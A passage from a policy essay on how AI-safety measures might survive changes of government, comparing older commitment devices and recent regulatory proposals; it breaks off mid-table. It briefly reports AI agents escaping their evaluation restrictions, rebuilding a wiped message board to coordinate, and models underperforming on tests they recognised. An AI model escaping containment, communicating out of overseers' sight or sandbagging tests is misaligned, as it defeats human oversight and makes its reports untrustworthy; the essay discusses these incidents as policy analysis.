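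Both parties have some interest in a single national rule. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed to write existing federal programmes into law and suspend state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Anthropic privately sent lawmakers a draft bill that would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. After the draft leaked and critics objected, the company promised to rewrite parts of it.

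Whether to accept such a trade depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal statute would cover the whole country, but if Congress suspended the state laws and then let the federal rules lapse or go unenforced, nothing would remain in force. One president or company would also have a harder time winning over fifty legislatures than one Congress.

### What the November election changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). By the next morning they had taken seven Republican seats in the Senate (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*), and later counts increased the margin. On 1 December they led 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

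AI contributed to the result, though it is unclear how much. AP attributes the defeat mainly to high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or a data centre near their homes. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, but these measures would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

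The president still has a veto, and he has promised to use it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans to pass one. To override a veto they would need 67 senators and 290 members of the House, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who favours much stricter rules, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but not enough votes in Congress to override a veto at today's level of concern.

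Wiblin expects more from methods that avoid the president's veto. Congress could fund CAISSI through the annual defence or budget bills, which presidents find hard to reject. The Senate can question or refuse nominees for AI posts. Committees can require company staff to testify under oath, which neither Biden's order nor Trump's accord made possible. Democrats have not agreed on who would lead this work, because some incoming committee chairs oppose a special AI panel that would take subjects away from them.

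Investigations can reveal whether the companies are keeping their promises, but only a law can make them do so. The election's most dependable effect may be on state laws. After 3 January, Republicans will no longer control the floor of either chamber, so a bill that overrides state laws without strong federal rules in return is unlikely to pass. Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments, which makes further state laws more likely.

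### What kept going

Executive orders and voluntary pledges were the least durable. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and had to ask companies again for promises similar to those they had made under Biden. Technical staff lasted better. The American and British governments both found a use for people who can test whether a model could help build a weapon, even when political leaders disliked the word "safety". But these staff depend on political support. CAISI has struggled with its leadership, while the British institute, whose legal basis is equally weak, has had steady support and more money.

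The laws have so far stayed in force, though legislators have openly changed some of them. No determined opponent has yet been in charge of enforcing any of them. The EU kept the same Commission president, and California's law has been in force only under the governor who signed it, whose successor takes office in January 2027.

Overlapping rules from several jurisdictions have also kept some duties in force when one government lost interest. Throughout 2026, a developer based in California that sold in Europe had to publish its safety plans under state law and assess large-scale risks under EU law, regardless of federal policy. The protection is partial, because no state or European regulator can do the classified testing that a national security agency can, and American developers remain subject to a federal government that can restrict a model one month and lift the restriction the next.

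## What survived a change of leader, and why

Most of the AI measures are less than three years old, so we can learn little from the survival of some of them. Older devices have had more time to face leaders who wanted to get rid of them. The table compares fifteen cases. A hostile leader is one who tried to end, weaken or ignore the device while in office.

| Device | Legal basis | Who can end it | Power | Measurable target | Organised supporters | Hostile leader | Outcome |
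|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Statute | Congress | Sets interest rates | Inflation and employment | Banks and investors | Trump, 2025 | Governor keeps her post while her case continues |
| Turkey's central bank | Statute | Parliament, but the president picks governors | Sets interest rates | Inflation | Investors | Erdoğan, 2019 | Law unchanged, three governors dismissed |
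| FTC and similar US commissions | Statute | Congress | Binding rules and penalties | None | No single group | Trump, 2025 | Kept powers, lost independence |
| UK Climate Change Act | Statute | Simple majority in Parliament | Committee advises, courts check plans | Emissions caps | Climate campaigners | None | Intact, but repeal promised |
| Climate Commission, Australia | None | A minister | Public information | None | Climate campaigners | Abbott, 2013 | Closed within a day |
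| Climate Change Authority, Australia | Statute | Both houses of Parliament | Advice | None of its own | Climate campaigners | Abbott, 2013 | Survived, but shrank |
| Israel's commissioner | Statute | Knesset, or a Speaker who appoints nobody | Could delay bills | None | Students and environmental groups, too late | Speaker and coalition, 2006 | Left vacant, then abolished |
| Hungary's commissioner | Constitution and statute | Two-thirds of parliament | Could suspend decisions and go to court | None | Local communities | Orbán, 2011 | Demoted to deputy |
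| Wales's commissioner | Statute | Simple majority in the Senedd | Reviews that public bodies must answer | Goals without figures | Officials and professionals | None | Intact |
| Germany's climate targets | Constitution and statute | Parliament, within limits judges set | Courts can reject laws | Emissions targets | Climate campaigners | None | National targets kept, sector limits loosened |
| China's binding targets | Party plan | Central Committee | Affects officials' careers | Figures for each province | None outside the state | None | Kept, some measures redefined |
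| Biden's AI order | Presidential order | Any president | Reporting duties | Deadlines for agencies | None strong | Trump, 2025 | Revoked on his first day |
| US AI Safety Institute | None | Commerce secretary | Voluntary tests | None | Officials who use its tests | Trump, 2025 | Renamed twice, unstable leadership |
| UK AI Safety Institute | None | A minister | Voluntary tests | None | Officials who use its tests | None | Renamed, still funded |
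| EU rules on frontier AI | EU regulation | European Parliament and most member states | Fines | Start dates fixed in law | None strong | None | Unchanged |

Nine of these devices have faced a hostile leader. Three kept their main function, though two of those, Australia's Climate Change Authority and the American AI institute, ended up weaker. The six that have not faced one are all still in place. Survival so far is therefore weak evidence of good design, and the nine tested cases are the most useful for judging explanations of why some devices last.

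### Legal rank

The obvious explanation is that law protects a commitment device, and that higher law protects it better. A new president could end Biden's order with a signature. In Australia, Tony Abbott could close the body that had no statute behind it, but not the one set up by statute.

The largest body of evidence comes from the United States. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's official manual to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had ended (59 per cent, although the article prints 62). An agency counted as ended if the government abolished it or changed its name, location and functions together. Another agency usually took over its work. Scholars had long assumed that government agencies almost never end. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 27 of 421 had ended, but he left out any agency that the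 government had both created and closed between his survey years, 1923 and 1973.

Lewis also estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that a surviving agency will end in a given year. The rate was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president at the agency's founding. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and more than three times as high when control of both had passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action.

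*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) uses nearly the same data and shows that some legal features also help an agency last. Its estimates imply that a founding statute multiplies an agency's typical lifetime by about 1.6, a limit on seats per party by 3.2 and fixed terms by 1.5, though the last estimate is statistically weak. Having a commission in charge instead of a single head halves the lifetime. These effects multiply together in the model, so a commission with fixed terms and a party limit should last about two and a half times as long as an otherwise similar agency with a single head and neither of those features.

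Lewis's explanation is that Congress changes its views more slowly than the presidency changes hands. An agency that the president cannot steer stays closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. He had to assume this, because no measure of policy works across all agencies. He also could not measure client support for each agency, so some of the effect he credits to legal design may come from that support.

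These studies leave out purely advisory bodies, so they offer little evidence about climate committees or future-generations commissioners. They also measure whether an organisation lasts, not whether it stays independent. By that measure, the FTC survived 2026 and Turkey's central bank survived Erdoğan. The US Supreme Court has since removed the protection from dismissal that gave fixed terms and party limits most of their force.

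Hungary's commissioner fits this explanation worst. Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, compares eight independent guardians of future generations, and only the Hungarian office and its successor had a link to the constitution. Legal rank protects a device from leaders who lack the votes to change the law, but Fidesz had enough votes to replace the constitution, so the link did not protect the commissioner.

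### Support at the start, and targets

Support from several parties at the founding seems to explain why Britain's Climate Change Act had a quiet first fifteen years. Israel's commissioner fits this explanation worst. Rose counts Israel and Hungary among the countries where the office began with broad cross-party support, but in Israel an opposition party later joined in backing the bill to abolish the post. New Zealand's climate commission also began with the support of both main parties, and ministers proposed to narrow its role within seven years. Parties can easily support a device before it has disadvantaged anyone. All four of the guardians that ended did so close to a change of government, so support at that moment probably matters more than support at the founding.

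A measurable target should help because others can see when a government misses it. The British carbon budgets and the German national targets fit this explanation, but Germany's yearly limits for each sector of the economy do not. Those limits were the most precise rule in Germany's climate law, and the government loosened them after transport kept missing its limit. Targets that require action early also provoke opposition early, and the national targets may have been easier to keep because they are further away and no single minister answers for them.

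### Supporters with something to lose, and modest powers

A device should last longer if an organised group would suffer from its loss. For the Federal Reserve, that group is investors. Turkey fits this explanation worst, because investors and ordinary savers there lost heavily, yet Erdoğan won re-election in 2023.

Others recommend modest powers because they think politicians abolish bodies that get in their way. Rose scored the bodies' formal powers out of 21. Hungary's original commissioner scored 19 and Israel's 15, and neither lasted, while the surviving Welsh commissioner scored 12. But the weakest body, France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations, scored 6 and did not last either. The government left it empty after its president resigned in 1995 in protest at nuclear weapons tests. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission and Malta's Guardian of Future Generations had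 equal scores, but only the Maltese body survives. When its members stepped down because it had too little money, the government increased its funding.

Rose concludes that guardians with medium powers last best, but Hungary's deputy commissioner, who scores 13, should not count as support. The attack on the office produced that score, so it could not have protected the office beforehand.

The Federal Reserve fits the modest-powers explanation worst, because it can push the country into recession and has lasted since 1913. The case of Hungary's first commissioner shows that using strong powers with restraint is not enough to ensure survival.

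The number of people who must agree to end a device, taken from the column on who can end it, explains survival better than any of the five explanations. Abbott needed the Senate's agreement and did not get it. Trump needed the Supreme Court to accept his dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor, and it refused. In Turkey, Israel and Hungary, by contrast, the president or the ruling majority could take the decisive step without anyone else's consent. The American commissions seemed to have the same protection as the Federal Reserve until the Court sided with the president. The American AI institute is an exception, because it survived even though a single cabinet member could have closed it and chose to keep it.

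### Would voters pay for a long-term promise?

Leaders may hesitate to attack a commitment device that voters trust. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, start with a taxpayer whom the government asks to pay now for a later benefit. The tax is certain but the benefit is not, because officials may pursue their own aims and a later government may change the policy.

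Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, describe three online experiments with representative samples of voting-age Americans. In one, all participants read about crumbling roads and bridges and a proposal to fund repairs by raising the petrol tax a few cents a gallon. The researchers randomly varied who would manage the money. Support was one-third higher when the manager was local government or the Army Corps of Engineers, the military's construction arm, than when it was Congress. Among conservatives, replacing Congress with local government doubled support.

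The other two experiments varied the budget rules. Putting the tax revenue in a trust fund, a separate account that the government may spend only on the stated purpose, raised support for investments ranging from environmental protection to border control. Giving budget decisions to a panel of unelected, non-partisan officials had little effect on support. The trust fund is a constraining device and the panel an insulating one, so these results favour rules over independent bodies.

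Citizens can understand a rule for where the money goes, but they seldom know what unelected officials want. González-Ricoy adds that voters cannot punish insulated officials for breaking a promise. This is persuasive, but in the petrol tax experiment people trusted the Army Corps, which is also unelected, more than Congress. People may instead distrust officials they have never heard of, in which case an independent body could earn trust by building a track record.

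The experiments also measure survey respondents' willingness to pay for something new, in one country where trust in Congress is low. They do not test whether voters would punish a leader who emptied the trust fund ten years later. The Federal Reserve's example suggests that an insulated body can manage without much public enthusiasm if a smaller group with money at stake is watching it. A new body for a danger that nobody has yet experienced has no such group, so the findings on public support matter more for such a body.

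### Opponents in a democracy, founders in an autocracy

In a democracy, a commitment device has to survive its founders' opponents taking power. The British Act survived a change of governing party and a change back before it faced its first serious threat, which came when the Conservatives saw an advantage in promising repeal. Lewis's figures on American agencies fit this pattern, since agencies are most at risk when the opposing party wins full control of government.

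In China, where the next leader rises through the same party, Hu Jintao's binding targets passed to Xi Jinping without conflict. The danger there comes from the founder, or from any leader strong enough to ignore the founder's rules. Mao abandoned his own party's steel goals within two years, and under Xi the planners have changed what some targets measure. An elected leader who gathers enough power poses the same danger. Turkey's central bank lost its independence without any change of leader.

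An autocracy's commitment device may also last too long, as China's birth limits did, because no party can campaign against it. In a democracy, the opposition can end harmful devices, though it also threatens good ones.

There is no count of devices in autocracies comparable to the American one. Rose's wider survey covered only the 84 countries and territories classed as free by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberty. One country's planning system and one central bank are a weak basis for generalising about autocracies.

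### Which cases exist to compare

Countries did not adopt these devices at random, so a device may last because its country already cared about the long term. Adam Posen made this argument about low inflation and independent central banks. Central banks also work in a field where mistakes show up within a year or two. Climate committees began in rich democracies that were already cutting emissions. Bodies for future generations are mostly European. The first four date from 1993, the year after a United Nations summit on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro, and the United States, Australia, Italy, Spain and Poland have never had one at national level.

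There is some evidence against that suspicion. Some philosophers argue that a short-sighted democracy would never create a strong guardian, so Rose checked whether the three strongest arose under five conditions that should make it easier: few governing parties, institutions that are easy to change, fast growth, low unemployment, and values such as altruism and concern for the environment. Wales clearly met four, Hungary one and Israel none. Strong guardians can therefore appear under unfavourable conditions, but only the Welsh one, which had the most favourable conditions, still has its original form. The survey cannot include proposals that failed before anyone took office.

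Comparisons within one country avoid part of the problem. Australia's two climate bodies faced the same prime minister in the same year, and the most plausible reason for their different outcomes is their different legal footing. The FTC and the Federal Reserve came before the same judges on the same day, and Congress had protected both from dismissal without cause. But the Federal Reserve's protection held by a single vote, so one different justice could have led to the same outcome for both.

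## Adapting each device to catastrophic AI risk

Central banks and climate committees deal with things governments can measure, and most of the older devices work over years or decades. To protect AI precautions from a change of leader, a government would have to adapt these devices to a danger that nobody can yet measure and that may change within months. Several people have proposed ways to do this.

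### How AI risk differs from inflation and emissions

A central bank can measure its progress by the inflation rate, and a climate committee can use tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI risk has no comparable measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on how to model it. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by breaking it into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. This works because they know most of the ways a reactor can fail. A frontier model does many kinds of work in open-ended settings, so nobody can write an equivalent list of its possible failures. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk models but does not define the term.

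Secrecy makes measurement harder. Most knowledge of a model's dangerous abilities stays inside the company that built it. A government that tests the model cannot publish everything it finds, because an account of how the model can help someone build a weapon is itself dangerous.

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a regulator would have few firms to watch, but each would have a strong reason to influence it. When Turkey's president dismissed a central bank governor in March 2021, investors sold the lira as soon as markets reopened. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that no market continuously reprices an AI company according to the risk it creates, so dismissing an AI regulator would probably not cause a similar market reaction.

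States are also rivals in AI. A country benefits from lowering its own inflation whatever its neighbours do, but if it slows its AI companies, it may fear that a rival will overtake it. China suspects that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026).

The last difference is speed. A model's task length is how long a skilled person would need to do the jobs that the model completes about half the time. If task length doubles every four months, which is about the recent pace, it would grow by the amounts in the table over the periods that existing institutions use.

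| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress report | 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| US presidential term | 4 years | 12 | 4,096 times |
| Chinese five-year plan | 5 years | 15 | 32,768 times |
| Lead time of a British carbon budget | 12 years | 36 | about 69 billion times |

If models could handle a one-hour task when a president took office, they could handle a task of about two years of full-time work when the term ended. The last row turns one hour into more than 30 million years of work, which is too extreme to be a forecast, but it shows that nobody could choose a sensible AI limit twelve years ahead. Even if task length doubled only every eight months, it would grow 64-fold in a presidential term. Task length does not measure danger, because some short tasks are more dangerous than long ones, but its growth shows how quickly a rule about today's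 models can become outdated.

Long lead times suit climate policy because power stations last for decades. An AI law would do better to fix who must act and by when, and let someone revise the technical thresholds several times a year.

The speed of AI development may also bring the harm sooner. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that misaligned AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, a leader who neglects the risk may still be in office when the harm comes, which gives leaders an ordinary political reason to act. A leader who doubts the forecast may still take the chance.

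### An agency whose members the president can dismiss

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the law professor Cass Sunstein proposes a five-member American agency that could investigate companies, require regular disclosures, write rules and impose civil penalties. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It would report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and public versions. Sunstein leaves open whether the agency should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

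He would like the commission to be independent, but thinks Congress probably cannot make it so after *Slaughter*. He suggests that the president could instead promise publicly to dismiss members only for cause. No court would enforce this promise. In Reeves's terms, it is a reputational commitment, which might restrain the president who made it but not a successor who has made no such promise.

Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, draws a harsher conclusion in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet department exists. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office that can block a model's release, and the Treasury has its own plan. Gadinis objects that each proposal gives the final say to an official whom the president can dismiss at will.

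This is a good reason not to rely on an agency alone, but an agency could still be useful. The American testing centre continued much of its technical work under a president who disliked its original purpose. A statute can also place duties directly on companies, and these would apply no matter who ran the agency. A president could still decline to enforce those duties or could use the agency's powers for other ends, and Congress would struggle to take those powers back.

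Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, favours an AI agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics say such an agency would stifle AI. The commission approved no new reactor for construction for more than thirty years before 2012. Regulation was only one reason. Costs also rose, electricity demand grew more slowly than expected, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power. The criticism still matters politically, because a regulator with a reputation for blocking everything gives a president an excuse to order it to hurry, as Trump did with the commission.

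One reply is to regulate AI models the way governments regulate drugs. As the Observer column puts it, laboratories may experiment freely but may not sell a product until somebody has tested it. This would leave most research alone, but it would not have covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own evaluations. A rule that covers internal use would address that danger, but it would slow research directly, as critics fear. How much it would slow research depends on how long the checks take and how many models they cover.

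### A private body with a public supervisor

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry funds FINRA, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop.

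The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI advisers to the National Security Agency and NIST, accepts the basic form but identifies several problems, mainly the influence of money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the public lost trust in the ratings. FINRA guards against this influence by giving public governors a majority on its board. The board can still suffer "composition drift", in which its public members acquire conflicts of interest and the majority moves away from public priorities.

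An AI body would find access and secrecy harder to manage than FINRA does. Companies now decide release by release what outside testers may see, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. A body with early access to every frontier model would also become a prime target for spies. To limit the influence of industry money, the Council proposal would separate the body's functions. Neutral funders would pay for the standards that define "safe", and companies would pay only for shared testing tools.

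Gadinis prefers a board that writes standards and leaves the checking to auditors, an idea he takes from accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee to write common rules, and for about 25 years it was run like a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board with full-time members, who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require them.

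An obvious objection is that a similar change could take too long for AI. The change from club to independent board took 28 years. Over that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 84 times at a rate of one doubling every four months. Independent standards also cannot guarantee honest auditors. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, had to follow the rules of an independent American standards board, but its auditors depended on the company for fees.

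Gadinis could reply that AI has a head start, since companies already publish safety frameworks and let some outsiders test their models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about banking supervision, which began by agreement among banks before statute made it binding. But the accounting club became independent only when a regulator with something to withhold insisted on it. The SEC could do the same for AI, but the president can now probably remove its members at will.

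A president cannot dismiss the board of a private body, but American courts generally expect a private body with regulatory power to answer to a public agency. A board that could block an AI model's release would therefore come under the president's influence through the agency supervising it. A board that only wrote standards could be more independent. California, the EU or a large insurer could require audits against those standards even if the federal government lost interest, much as international accounting standards spread without American adoption.

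AI companies could capture either kind of board, because most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Mehta suggests waiting periods before officials may join those companies, public records of private meetings, and enough in-house expertise to check what companies claim. These measures help most when the board pays well enough to keep its staff.

### Rules borrowed from bank supervision

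After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk. Mehta proposes similar rules for AI models that companies use internally, with more testing and tighter controls for riskier models.

The first estimates how much harm a model could do if it went wrong:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

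Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems at the time. Suppose a model took 100 units of computing power to train, has an autonomy of 0.8 and reaches half as many users and systems as the most widely used one. Its total score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 40. If the company confined it to a test environment with a reach of 0.01, the total would fall to 0.8. Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models so that a confined one does not count as harmless, which looks sensible after the July breach.

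The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to testers who are independent and have good access. In Mehta's provisional weights, full access to a model's internals counts as 1 and ordinary use from outside as 0.2. An independent institute that spends 1,000 hours with ordinary access gets 200 weighted hours. If a company's own team counts as 0.3 for independence, it gets 300 for the same time with full access. This gives companies a reason to let outsiders examine the model's internals. The third measure scores, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

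Poor scores would bring stricter network isolation, slower deployment and more independent audits. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities rise unusually fast. A published index would signal such a surge. The regulator would have to respond publicly but could decide against tightening. Mehta expects rules that relax in quiet periods to survive political change better than rules that only tighten.

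He raises the main objection himself. A bank's accounts have to balance, so an auditor can check them, but nothing comparable constrains an AI company's estimates. Even with that check, banks lowered their risk estimates by choosing favourable assumptions, until regulators stopped a bank's own estimate from falling below 72.5 per cent of the standard one. AI capabilities change within weeks or quarters, so a regulator has less time to judge the estimates, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. Figures that look precise could therefore give false assurance.

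Another weakness of the first measure is that it scores autonomy relative to the leading system, so the scores would not change if every company's models became twice as autonomous at once. The index would not capture that increase unless computing power or a separate test revealed it.

Mehta answers that regulators should test and correct the measures in pilot exercises before relying on them. That is fair, and it means the measures are not yet ready to be used to decide whether a model may run. The procedure around the measures is more useful for now, because a regulator could publish a rougher index and explain its decision each time the index moved.

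Mehta also warns that a government could misuse the information to coerce companies or demand secret access to their models. He recommends legal limits on how officials use it and clauses that make the system lapse unless the legislature renews it. But such a clause also lets a government that opposes the system end it by doing nothing, as the Knesset did when it left its commissioner's post empty.

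### A watchdog that ministers must answer

An AI risk committee modelled on the UK's Climate Change Committee would need a faster timetable. A yearly report would arrive after AI capabilities had doubled three times, so a report every four months would match the pace better. Ministers could have 30 days to reply instead of several months. The committee would also need a legal right to examine unreleased models, whereas climate advisers could rely on published emissions data.

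Some findings would have to remain secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that officials be allowed to classify the contents of company records but never to hide that a record exists. The same rule would suit a committee's reports. Parliament would then know that ministers had received a warning, even if only a few members could read it.

In the United States, a purely advisory body has the best legal chance of staying independent after *Slaughter*. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026), who advised Joe Biden's commerce secretary, wants Congress to create a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of business, including AI developers. The commission would make its first report within six months. It would consider what the government needs to be able to do, what companies owe the public,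 how officials and companies should share information, and which alliances are most urgent, including agreements with China.

Baird's precedents are commissions that Congress set up after the Cold War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also show how slow commissions can be. In 2002 a private task force, convened by a foundation that Baird then led, needed at most six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence. The plan took another 20 months to appear in the official commission's findings, and became law only later. At one doubling every four months, 20 months would bring 32-fold growth. Baird partly avoids this delay by asking for embedded reviewers and government safety reviews right away, before the commission reports.

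Once a temporary commission disbands, it also can't check whether the government followed its advice. Congress could fix this by making the commission permanent and requiring the relevant officials to respond publicly to each report.

The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On 21 September 2026 it published a brief, recounted by Rosenbacke and colleagues, on how OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions between May and July. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After the company wiped a message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

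Such a panel could give courts some agreed science on AI, as the IPCC's reports did for Dutch judges on climate. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard to dispute but also lets them press for softer wording. They would press harder over AI, because the leading countries are rivals and the panel would be assessing their own companies. The IPCC also takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment. An AI panel could issue short briefs in its experts' names as events happened, and ask governments to approve only a yearly summary.

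Rosenbacke and colleagues object that watchdogs can warn but cannot stop anything. They argue that control requires someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and halt it, and who has something to lose by failing to act. They eventually want a supervisor with the power to stop a company, but first they ask each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. A watchdog could use these figures immediately, because they would let outsiders see the problem when a company builds faster each year without checking any faster.

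### What commissioners, courts and planners would need

A future-generations commissioner needs a list of questions that public bodies must answer, and Rosenbacke and colleagues offer one. A satisfactory answer names the person responsible for the decision, gives a date and a figure that others can check, and either describes a way of stopping the system that somebody has used or tested or admits that there isn't one. No government has adopted this standard. It would suit a commissioner who examined how hospitals, councils and ministries hand decisions over to AI, since their paper argues that people lose control "one delegation at a time". It would have less effect on frontier developers, because commissioners usually oversee public bodies.

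AI risk threatens people who can already vote as well as future generations, so having someone speak for people not yet born matters less than it does for climate change. A commissioner may still help keep the subject in view when voters are worried about something else.

Courts need a standard set by someone else, but no government has fixed an acceptable level of AI risk, and experts do not agree on how to calculate one. A judge asked to order a particular reduction in that risk would therefore have less to rely on than the judges in *Urgenda* did. The Dutch state also conceded most of the climate science in that case, whereas a government sued over AI risk would probably dispute forecasts of catastrophe.

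Company safety frameworks are the nearest substitute. Sixteen developers made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several have since published the danger levels at which they would act. California now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, so a court could check whether a company had followed its own. But a company can write a separate framework to satisfy the law. In the AI newsletter commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic did this and keeps another framework as its main policy, and suspects that only the main one is meant seriously.

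Judges could more easily enforce a duty to have a plan, because it would need no agreed measure of risk. If a statute required ministers to prepare for a serious AI incident, a court could check whether the plan existed and whether ministers had seen its weaknesses, as English judges did with the net zero strategies. Few countries have written such a duty into law.

A Chinese-style plan target needs a figure that an official can influence and a superior can check. Two candidates, neither of which is in the national plan, are the share of frontier models that independent testers examine before a company uses them internally and the share of serious incidents that companies report within 15 days, California's deadline.

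Planners would have to choose the figure carefully. If officials lost points for each incident, they would have a reason to hide incidents, so a veto should apply to failure to report them. Test scores would bring a new kind of gaming, by the models themselves. Chinese officials once stuffed cotton into air monitors, but Mehta cites research in which AI models underperformed on tests they recognised. Whether a test took place would therefore be a more reliable measure than its result.

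### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed US legislation that combines several of these devices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider power to slow the most advanced development.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the regulation proposed by Anthropic's CEO. Companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents. A government agency or an approved outsider would test the models, and officials could block training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The authorities could also stop the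 training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

The speed limit, the newest idea, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement.

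The effect of a 90-day wait depends on how much each model contributes to the next. Suppose a new generation takes four months, doubles the length of the tasks that models can complete, and can begin only when the previous one is ready to help build it. The wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months, so a presidential term would contain about 7 doublings instead of 12. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models.

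This design would survive a new president better than most. If Congress wrote the 60 or 90 days into the statute, no president could shorten the period by order. But extending the period and enforcing it would both depend on officials whom the president can dismiss.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Its shares began trading in November and rose 5 per cent on the day the essay appeared (ot.gr, *Anthropic*, 2026), although the rise may have had other causes. A leading company can gain from rules that slow its rivals or that smaller firms cannot afford to follow. In October a backlash against its leaked AI bill put the company on the defensive (Gold, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, 2026). Amodei now says that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions would have some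 disadvantage for Anthropic.

The company has also voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and is trying out a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one he proposes for everyone. He wants a law because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. Voluntary promises can also change under the same leader. Mehta notes that Anthropic replaced its earlier commitments to pause development when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026.

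Critics on both sides object to the proposal. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Democratic congressman Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, and has a bill with Sanders to impose one. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. That argument is weaker against a pause that every leading country joined, and thezvi asks him to say whether he would support one.

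The same commentator approves of the five principles but asks who would audit the risk reports and what would happen to companies that wrote empty ones. Evaluators inside the companies have also had less than full employee access so far, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Amodei's principles give officials the power to act on a bad report but do not ensure that they will want to use it.

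### Two combined designs

The two designs below are illustrations, and no legislature is considering them. Each combines several devices so that a hostile leader would have to defeat more than one. The dates and periods are examples.

| | Parliamentary state | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Expert committee with a legal right to test models | Bipartisan commission that Congress appoints and funds |
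| Reports | 1 February, 1 June and 1 October | The same dates, to Congress |
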